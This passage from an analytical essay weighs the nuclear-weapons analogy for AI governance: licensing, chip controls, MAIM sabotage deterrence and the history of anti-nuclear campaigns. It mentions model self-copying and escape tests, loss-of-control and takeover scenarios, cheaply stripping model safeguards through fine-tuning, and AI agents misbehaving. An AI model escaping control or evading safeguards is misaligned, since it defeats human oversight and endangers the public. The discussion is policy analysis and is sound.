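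Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, agreed about the agency, but Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing regulators to control risky uses of AI, such as in elections, and thought that only some tools might need a licence. When a senator returned to reactors later in the hearing, Altman called the comparison "a great analogy", as Kamel reports in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (2024). GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reported that he had accepted the same level of scrutiny for powerful AI as for nuclear reactors, which is a bigger commitment than accepting a licence.

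Graham was comparing AI with nuclear power plants, not bombs. Licensing suits technology that companies build for profit and that could cause a terrible accident. Altman's outline fits this comparison. An agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", and models would have to pass safety tests, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would check the results. He told the senators that he meant future systems, not the models of 2023. He said the easiest way to decide which systems needed a licence was by the computing power used to build them, but he preferred to go by dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

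However, AI is harder to license than a reactor because no agreed test shows that a highly capable system will stay under control. An applicant for a reactor licence can calculate what will happen if a pump fails, because engineers understand the physics and have run similar reactors for decades. An AI agency could refuse every licence until such a test existed, which would amount to a ban. It could also accept weaker evidence, but a licence would then guarantee much less than the public assumed. Marcus preferred the Food and Drug Administration as a model, partly because a company would have to argue that its product's benefits outweighed the harms. Drug regulators can approve medicines that nobody fully understands because they rely on trials, but nobody can run a trial of whether a superintelligence would take over.

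Altman no longer supported licences by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). A different party now controlled the Senate, and the hearing was called "Winning the AI Race". The senators' focus had shifted in two years from how to make AI safe to how America could stay ahead. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes executives from four companies urging a hands-off approach.

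### What inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from civilian sites to make them. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), an article for the British think tank Chatham House, explains why these checks are possible. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them.

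The checks, known as safeguards, resemble an audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit, weigh and sample the material, and compare the results with the government's records. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, which can reveal undeclared work. Their benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. Kamel gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Afina and Lewis consider the system extraordinarily successful, although it failed in Iraq in the late 1980s and did not stop North Korea.

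AI's nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced computer chip. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips, and very few companies can make them. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the security researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, notes that NVIDIA dominates the design of the most advanced chips and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that governments treat these chips somewhat like nuclear material by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and requiring features that reveal a chip's location.

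Chips are harder to police than plutonium. They emit no radiation, so a secret data centre is harder to find than a secret enrichment plant. Horowitz and Kahn also point to reports of large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China. Moreover, the number of chips needed to train a given model keeps falling. Suppose a treaty required inspections of any site with more than 100,000 advanced chips, and better methods halved the number needed for a given model every year. After five years, about 3,100 chips would be enough to train that model, and inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary businesses. Better bomb designs can also reduce the amount of plutonium needed, but physics sets a minimum that hardly changes.

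The resemblance largely ends once a model exists. A thief who steals plutonium leaves the owner with less of it and can make only a few bombs, but one who copies a model may go unnoticed and can run as many copies as he has chips for. Klyman and Piliero add that it's cheap to remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data.

Chip controls are therefore most useful before and during training. They could still help a lot if the greatest danger comes from systems more powerful than today's and those systems need even more chips. Export controls at least delay the technology's spread, as Horowitz and Kahn accept, though they doubt that anyone can prevent it.

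An AI agency that copied the IAEA's rules would carry out only limited inspections in the countries most likely to build superintelligence. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept only limited ones.

### A bomb, a power station or an industry

Klyman and Piliero think the greatest difference is that civilian and military uses can be separated for nuclear technology but not for AI. A power station can run on uranium that is useless for a bomb, so the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries under which they receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. But the same AI system that helps a chemist find a new drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

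In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. "A nuclear bomb does one thing," he said, while AI is more like industrialisation. The Industrial Revolution also led to terrible weapons, including nuclear ones, but free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, not by letting the state take over every factory. Patel would do the same with AI, for example by banning cyberattacks whether a person or a machine carries them out.

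Patel's proposal works best when someone misuses AI, because there is a person to punish. If developers lose control of a system, nobody has chosen the destructive use, and a ban on it comes too late. Patel says he would not accept a private company being the only one able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers, but he expects many competing companies to have similar technology.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude old bomb changes how others treat it. AI, they say, is useful by degrees, so a country with slightly worse models is only slightly worse off. They too concede that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they consider the idea vague and unproven. Both objections are therefore stronger for the AI that most businesses use than for the systems that people fear could cause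 extinction, and neither will persuade someone who expects one laboratory to pull far ahead.

Private companies also lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. Private development makes a secret state monopoly harder to establish and gives governments less direct control. But it can make regulation easier, because a government can license companies within its borders, which it can't do with a foreign army's missiles. Private development therefore fits Graham's comparison with power plants better than any comparison with bombs.

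The evidence of harm also differs. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons could do. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. The Hugging Face incident has since shown that AI agents can misbehave, but not that a much stronger system would cause a catastrophe.

People who take the risk seriously can answer that AI today should be compared with nuclear weapons in 1939, not 1945. After the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938, physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory, and some tried to prevent a catastrophe before anyone had built a bomb. If governments had waited for victims, they would have waited until Hiroshima. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the absence of victims settles the matter, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about AI. By 1939 physicists could measure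 the neutrons released when atoms split and calculate whether a chain reaction might follow, whereas AI researchers have no such theory.

Loss of control is also where AI least resembles a bomb. Apart from accidents and false alarms, leaders decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and treaties and threats are meant to influence that decision. A superintelligence that nobody can stop might do things that no leader wanted. A reactor accident is a closer parallel because the operators don't intend it either, though a reactor can't anticipate what they will do next, as a superintelligence might.

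In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Stanford security scholars Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that the threat from AI is better compared to nuclear winter than to a nuclear attack. They think equating AI with the sudden destruction of an attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and harvests would fail far from any explosion, through a chain of effects that is hard to predict. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack see AI-generated disinformation and growing distrust as the start of a similar chain. Their comparison fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk well, but it leaves out the other half of the debate, which concerns a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

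### Why the comparison may still be useful

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that such differences don't make the comparison worthless. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history, strategy or institutions to draw lessons for governing AI. She reviewed 43 of them and sorted them into four problem areas:

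- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got around the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that a secret lead will give them time for it later.
- **International security and strategy.** These works deal with deterrence and competition between states. In one model of a technology race, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
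- **International institutions and agreements.** Scholars often discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of them also stress its limits.
- **Safety rules within a country.** Scholars borrow ideas from reactor regulation, such as making a developer show that risks stay below a set level, and from the laws on who pays after a nuclear accident.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies are not very similar. It gives strategists terms such as "deterrence" and "stability", which also help them say exactly how AI differs. It also offers warnings. The failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, suggests that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Finally, the comparison makes bold ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed equally bold ones to Churchill and Roosevelt.

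The point about warnings is convincing, since it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But Hatz's selection of works favours the comparison. She left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations. Many short critical articles would be excluded for one of those reasons. She also judged the comparison's value by how scholars use it. The review is therefore better evidence that the analogy helps researchers think than that it helps governments choose good policies.

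Hatz and the critics disagree less than their titles suggest. She reports that many scholars consider it inappropriate to copy any single institution, which is the critics' main complaint. They still differ about whether the effort is worthwhile. Horowitz and Kahn think that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time from more practical work through existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis say that fear of catastrophe is diverting attention from present harms. Both arguments are versions of the distraction hypothesis, but neither article measures whether any distraction took place.

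AI is also compared to many things other than nuclear weapons. In 2023 Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected 55 analogies for AI, and Hatz cites his work for examples that include the invention of fire, first contact with aliens and the human brain. Different analogies make different policies seem natural. Comparing AI to electricity suggests that governments should help everyone get connected, while comparing it to the arrival of aliens suggests that they should prepare for something they may not control. Afina and Lewis prefer climate change as a model, because an international scientific panel could gather evidence that countries trust even while they disagree about what to do. *Analysis of key AI analogies* warns that relying heavily on one comparison leads to blind spots and overconfidence. Before adopting a policy because it worked for uranium, policymakers could consider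 which policies a different comparison would support.

Hatz reports no experiment on how the nuclear comparison affects people who hear it, and the experiments on AI messages described earlier didn't isolate it. When Rethink Priorities tested the 2023 statement, all respondents saw the same sentence, so nobody can tell whether the mention of nuclear war affected their answers. Claims that the comparison frightens the public or makes the warnings more credible are therefore guesses. It may make AI seem more dangerous, but it may also reassure people, since the world has lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years.

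### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and knowing this would deter every state from trying.

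The argument relies on self-interest, so it doesn't require rival governments to trust each other or sign a treaty. Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, China is in danger along with everyone else. If they keep control, they could dictate terms to China. The Chinese government has a reason to stop the project in either case, and the American government would have the same reason if the roles were reversed.

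Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps that a state could take, from mild to severe:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by corrupting training data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the data centre.
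5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They hope states would seldom go beyond cyberattacks. To reduce the danger of a wider war, they recommend that governments say clearly which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack harmless data centres. They think the standoff would give states time and a reason to agree on ways to verify what each is doing, and they don't want it to last for decades.

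*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same reasoning to oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It argues that satellites could easily spot the project's facility and that China would respond if the United States tried to gain permanent superiority. It also draws on the nuclear comparison to reject a voluntary pause, the most popular alternative to a race, because armies want the very abilities that would trigger the pause and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped.

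MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD, a government retaliates after an attack that is hard to mistake, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on what its intelligence agencies believe about a rival's AI. It could strike too late because the rival made faster progress than expected, or strike a project that was never dangerous. MAIM also depends on each side's willingness to carry out a first strike, which in nuclear strategy would mean that deterrence had failed.

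History offers only mixed support for the claim that MAIM is already the default. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment equipment, but Stuxnet delayed the Iranian programme without ending it. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Great powers have mostly let their strongest rivals acquire nuclear weapons, even though they had much to lose. That counts against the claim, although it doesn't mean they would do the same with superintelligence.

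*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence would slow AI development but objects that it risks military escalation. If laboratories became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that protecting a project completely is impractical. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. A government that expected to gain lasting control of the world might still think the protection worth the money.

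### Restraint and race from the same comparison

Political scientists call it securitisation when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, whether or not it is one, and the audience accepts that it justifies exceptional measures. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, introduced the term in the 1990s. He argued that governments can then justify secrecy, emergency powers or force that they couldn't defend in ordinary politics. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons is an especially quick way to securitise it, because most people already accept exceptional measures to control nuclear weapons.

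People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may not get the policies they want. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for export controls by saying that an American decision to let NVIDIA sell advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." A few weeks later Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson took Amodei's comparison literally. He wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He concluded that unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate position, it should expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

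Thompson added that he didn't want Anthropic destroyed, and admitted that current models don't rival the American military, so his conclusion depends on Amodei's forecasts coming true. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, considers Thompson's argument the most influential version of the case that Anthropic was foolish to resist (Wiblin). Amodei had used the nuclear comparison to argue for keeping chips from a rival government, and Thompson's argument made it a reason for the US government to take control of Anthropic.

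Thompson also applied the comparison to China. He argued that if AI is as important as nuclear weapons, export controls that keep China from getting it could provoke an attack, because they give China more reason to destroy the Taiwanese factories that make everyone's chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the comparison in 2024 to argue that the government would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote. Patel, who quotes him, agrees that private companies are not ideal but sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. He fears that vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" would let a government ban any model that refused to help it spy on its citizens.

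Kamel warned in 2024 that treating AI as a security problem would encourage a narrow focus on competition with China and hold back cooperation. He proposed a bargain like the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero cite a more modest precedent, in which the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Rivals can help each other with safety while they compete, at least when the help doesn't reveal too much.

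The nuclear comparison can lead to restraint or to a race, depending mostly on which danger people have in mind. Someone who fears that China will have superintelligence first has a reason to build it sooner, but someone who fears that nobody could control it doesn't, because an American system that escaped would threaten Americans too. A government may believe in both dangers and still decide that losing the race is worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI.

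According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some Manhattan Project scientists feared before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided that a chance above three in a million would be too high, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 5 percent, nearly 17,000 times Compton's limit. The AI figure is less reliable, because the researchers were giving their opinion, while Compton's colleagues could calculate how heat spreads through air.

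## How public fear of nuclear weapons affected policy

Public fear of nuclear weapons probably helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles. But it did not lead to international control of the bomb in 1946, or to the nuclear freeze that about a million people marched for in New York in 1982. The leaders who signed the two treaties also had other reasons to do so, and historians still disagree about how much difference public fear made.

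### Frightened scientists, 1933–1946

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about atomic bombs before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more, could release enormous energy. He patented the idea, assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and later urged physicists to stop publishing work on fission. In 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, that letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, although a British report in 1941 probably did more to convince Washington that a bomb was practical. Szilard's most effective warning thus helped create the weapon he feared. In July 1945 he and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it before giving Japan a chance to surrender, but the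 petition never reached Truman.

Some people have cited Szilard as proof that one far-sighted person can reduce the danger from a new technology. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a study in which Katja Grace checked this story, and Hatz summarises her verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best. *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022) reviews a harsher report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who argue that the only reliable way to affect such decisions is to be the person who makes them. Langosco is convinced only that advisers need to understand the institutions they hope to influence. Szilard also had no public support, because the project was secret.

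After Hiroshima, the scientists who had built the first bombs could speak openly, and in November 1945 some of them founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article, "I write this to frighten you." The scientists' campaign had one clear success at home, helping to defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. Congress created a civilian commission instead.

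The scientists' larger aim was international control. In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international body run every dangerous stage of nuclear work. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" and that failure would make every man "the slave of fear" (Williams, 2005).

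The original proposal relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working, but Soviet negotiators wanted the bombs destroyed first. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes how the negotiations dragged on until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

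Too little fear is a poor explanation for the failure to put nuclear weapons under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he would probably have rejected any plan that stopped it.

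Fear also made many Americans want to keep the secret of the bomb. Large majorities said so in polls in late 1945. The scientists knew there was no essential secret to keep, as the nuclear-policy scholar Ankit Panda points out in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The historian Paul Boyer argued that the scientists' frightening talk had helped prepare the public to want nuclear superiority.

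### Fallout and the test ban

Fallout made the danger feel much more immediate. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

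The tests also spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium, so it passed from grass to cows and then through their milk into children's bones. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth, and in 1961 they reported that strontium-90 levels in the teeth had risen as testing increased. Scientists argued bitterly about how many cancers fallout would cause, but not about whether strontium-90 was in the milk.

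The campaigners simply wanted nuclear testing to stop. By early 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling had collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. The campaign group SANE ran newspaper advertisements, including one in 1962 that showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock looking worriedly at a small girl. The campaign took years to succeed. Adlai Stevenson called for an end to hydrogen-bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign and lost heavily. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed.

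On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In a television address the month before, President Kennedy gave four reasons for it. One was fallout, and he spoke of "the malformation of even one baby". He also hoped the treaty would reduce tension with the Soviet Union, slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and limit the arms race in a way that made America safer. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

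Fear of fallout therefore can't explain by itself why the treaty came in 1963. It could better explain the treaty's terms, which banned the tests that contaminated milk but allowed tests underground. But the difficulty of verification could also explain those terms. The two sides could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to tell an underground test from an earthquake.

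The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the radioactive contamination from nuclear tests, but the arms race went on. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and the protest movement shrank.

### The freeze movement

Mass protest returned in the early 1980s, when President Reagan expanded the American arsenal and some officials talked of winning a nuclear war. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and the Democratic Party backed it. In Western Europe, huge crowds protested against Soviet missiles already in place and American ones due to arrive in late 1983.

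Congress never imposed a nuclear freeze. The House passed a weakened resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one that autumn. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner argues that the movement still turned the Reagan administration towards arms control. Wittner is a peace activist as well as a historian, but his strongest evidence comes from officials who fought the freeze. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, took the movement seriously enough to tell officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days.

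The movement had the most effect where Congress or allied governments could withhold something the Reagan administration wanted. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that Reagan proposed. McFarlane recalled that to get any money, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name." European governments that were supposed to host American missiles feared their voters and demanded serious negotiations.

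In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which both sides would give up intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The offer may have been a gesture to calm the public. One arms-control official later said the administration made it so that negotiations would fail and it could deploy the American missiles, although other officials denied this. But when Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, removed the main obstacle to a deal in February 1987, the administration could hardly refuse an idea it had spent years promoting. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, which made the offer a real concession.

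George Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, credited "peace through strength" instead. Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that the American build-up had intimidated them. Gorbachev had a failing economy to rescue. The declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) include proposals for even deeper cuts, mostly from the Soviet side. Public pressure may have influenced Moscow too, since Gorbachev told colleagues that separating the missile talks from other disputes would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world."

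Reagan's own beliefs are another rival explanation for his willingness to negotiate. According to War on the Rocks, American records confirm his "deep loathing of nuclear weapons", and the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces his interest in the subject to long before he held office. He probably would have wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without the protests, but they made it harder for hardliners in his administration to stop him from negotiating.

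### What *The Day After* did

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports on surveys of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. Nuclear war had become more salient to people, and they were more likely to say they would do something to oppose it, especially if they had watched the film. But they also felt less able to make a difference, thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and had less desire to survive one.

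Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the controversy around it. Other events could also have contributed. That same week, the first of the new American missiles reached West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks.

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans just before and just after the broadcast, and checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. They found no change in views about nuclear arms and no new antinuclear movement, but support for Reagan unexpectedly rose. The two studies are compatible, since people can think about nuclear war more often, and feel worse about it, without changing their views on nuclear arms.

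Many Americans were already worried. Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023) reports that 59 percent worried "a lot" about nuclear war in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and 60 percent did in December. In a December poll on the country's top concern, 18 percent gave an answer related to nuclear war, higher than the year's average of 9 percent. That fits Schofield and Pavelchak's finding on salience, but the economy was still a much more common answer, at 52 percent.

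Reagan saw the film *The Day After* at Camp David before it aired. In his diary, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983). Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy." The diary only weakly supports this, because Reagan concluded that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent", which was already his policy. Gizmodo argues that he thought the film proved him right. He had also declared in April 1982, eighteen months before he saw the film, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

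Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984, which fits Craig's timing. But he may also have been responding to the approaching election or to a NATO exercise that had reportedly alarmed Soviet leaders in November. Powell repeats a popular story that Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the 1987 treaty, but Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth. At most, the film seems to have strengthened a fear that Reagan already had.

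### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan told Americans that a nuclear war would be even worse than they thought. In 1971 he had observed that a dust storm cooled the surface of Mars. He and four colleagues applied this effect to nuclear war and added the smoke from burning cities and forests, which Paul Crutzen and John Birks had studied in 1982. In their main scenario, sunlight fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures dropped to −25°C.

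Sagan's group discussed the results with other scientists in April 1983 and submitted a paper to the journal *Science*. Before it appeared in December, Sagan hired a public relations firm, organised a conference with a satellite link to Soviet scientists, and on 30 October described the results in *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers. A box headed "Something you can do" invited readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell notes that this remedy was small compared with the danger.

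Powell also found that Americans thought nuclear war no more likely after that autumn than before it. This is a poor test of Sagan's campaign, because he had said that a war would be worse, not more likely. The share of Americans who would rather die than survive an all-out nuclear war did rise from 53 percent in March 1982 to 63 percent in November 1985, though *The Day After* is as plausible a cause as Sagan's campaign.

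The first nuclear winter model left out the oceans' capacity to hold warmth. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model and found much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". In 1991, Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming in Asia, but it did not. Later climate models have again predicted severe cooling, though researchers still dispute how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years.

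Sagan wanted both sides to cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear winter was possible but argued that this strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile defences. Gorbachev said years later that knowing about nuclear winter had spurred him to act. This is the best evidence that the campaign mattered, but it is only one person's recollection, and he had other reasons to disarm. Going public early gained Sagan attention while people were listening. It also meant that when later estimates were less severe, opponents could dismiss the whole idea, even though a milder winter could still cause famine.

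### What separated success from failure

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when people remember them because the fear was so strong. Ord (2022) recommends reading the history of the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map. Still, some explanations fit the record better than others.

The Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed even though the destruction of Hiroshima was known around the world. Evidence of harm influenced policy more in the case of fallout, where the harm was still going on and governments could end most of it by stopping atmospheric tests.

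A specific demand helped only if rivals could agree to it without much trust in each other. The Baruch Plan was quite specific, but it required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb programme while America still had the only bombs. A ban on atmospheric tests required far less, and each side could check the other's compliance from a distance.

By organising, the freeze movement gained influence that Sagan's letter-writers lacked, through votes in Congress and through European governments. But fear doesn't always lead people to organise. Powell cites a study by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in politics, while those who thought annihilation likely and human survival unlikely tended to be less interested. This is only a correlation,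 but it fits the loss of confidence that Schofield and Pavelchak measured.

The clearest difference is that leaders on both sides wanted an agreement in 1963 and 1987, while at least one side did not in 1946. Public fear can be part of the reason leaders want one, as it was when Reagan's advisers worried about his re-election. It has seldom been enough when a leader saw no other advantage in a deal.

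### Which conditions hold for AI

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine than an AI takeover. Schoolchildren saw pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 1983 millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but no one has lived through anything like an AI takeover. The argument is convincing for Europe and Japan, but less so for the Americans who watched the film *The Day After*, most of whom had never seen a bombed city. Trippenbach and colleagues also claim that the film succeeded in changing opinion and policy, which neither the surveys nor Reagan's diary fully support.

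Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", because it could spread gradually, as electricity did. Even a sudden breakthrough might not convince everyone. Although American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

The harms AI already causes are its closest equivalent to nuclear fallout. Parents can picture a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself, just as they could once picture strontium-90 in a glass of milk. The test ban suggests that governments can act on such dangers, but that they may remove the visible harm and leave the larger threat in place.

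AI campaigners have specific demands, including a ban on superintelligence, but nobody can detect the training of an AI model from another continent the way they could detect an atmospheric nuclear test. Their marches have also been far smaller than the 1982 nuclear freeze march. However, some of the people who build AI are asking for limits, an advantage the freeze movement lacked. Rival governments would also share a reason for restraint if their leaders believed that losing control of AI was a real danger.

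On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The Future of Life Institute paid for the meeting. Senator Edward Markey, who had introduced the freeze resolution in the House in 1982, was among the politicians who contributed. Much of the discussion concerned the use of AI in nuclear forces, not extinction.

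The participants found the nuclear comparison "informative and incomplete". They doubted that governments could create a full equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI, partly because private companies build most AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends smaller steps that could grow over time, such as a rule that AI may never launch nuclear weapons, better testing, and regular exchanges between governments, developers and outside experts. The participants also wanted people to specify which AI systems and uses they meant, because debate makes no progress when people treat "AI" as one thing.

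The history of nuclear arms control gives this gradual approach some support, since the sweeping 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed, while the more limited test ban treaty of 1963 succeeded. But after 1963 most of the protesters stopped protesting, and the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing for another two decades.

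## How public alarm about AI reaches governments

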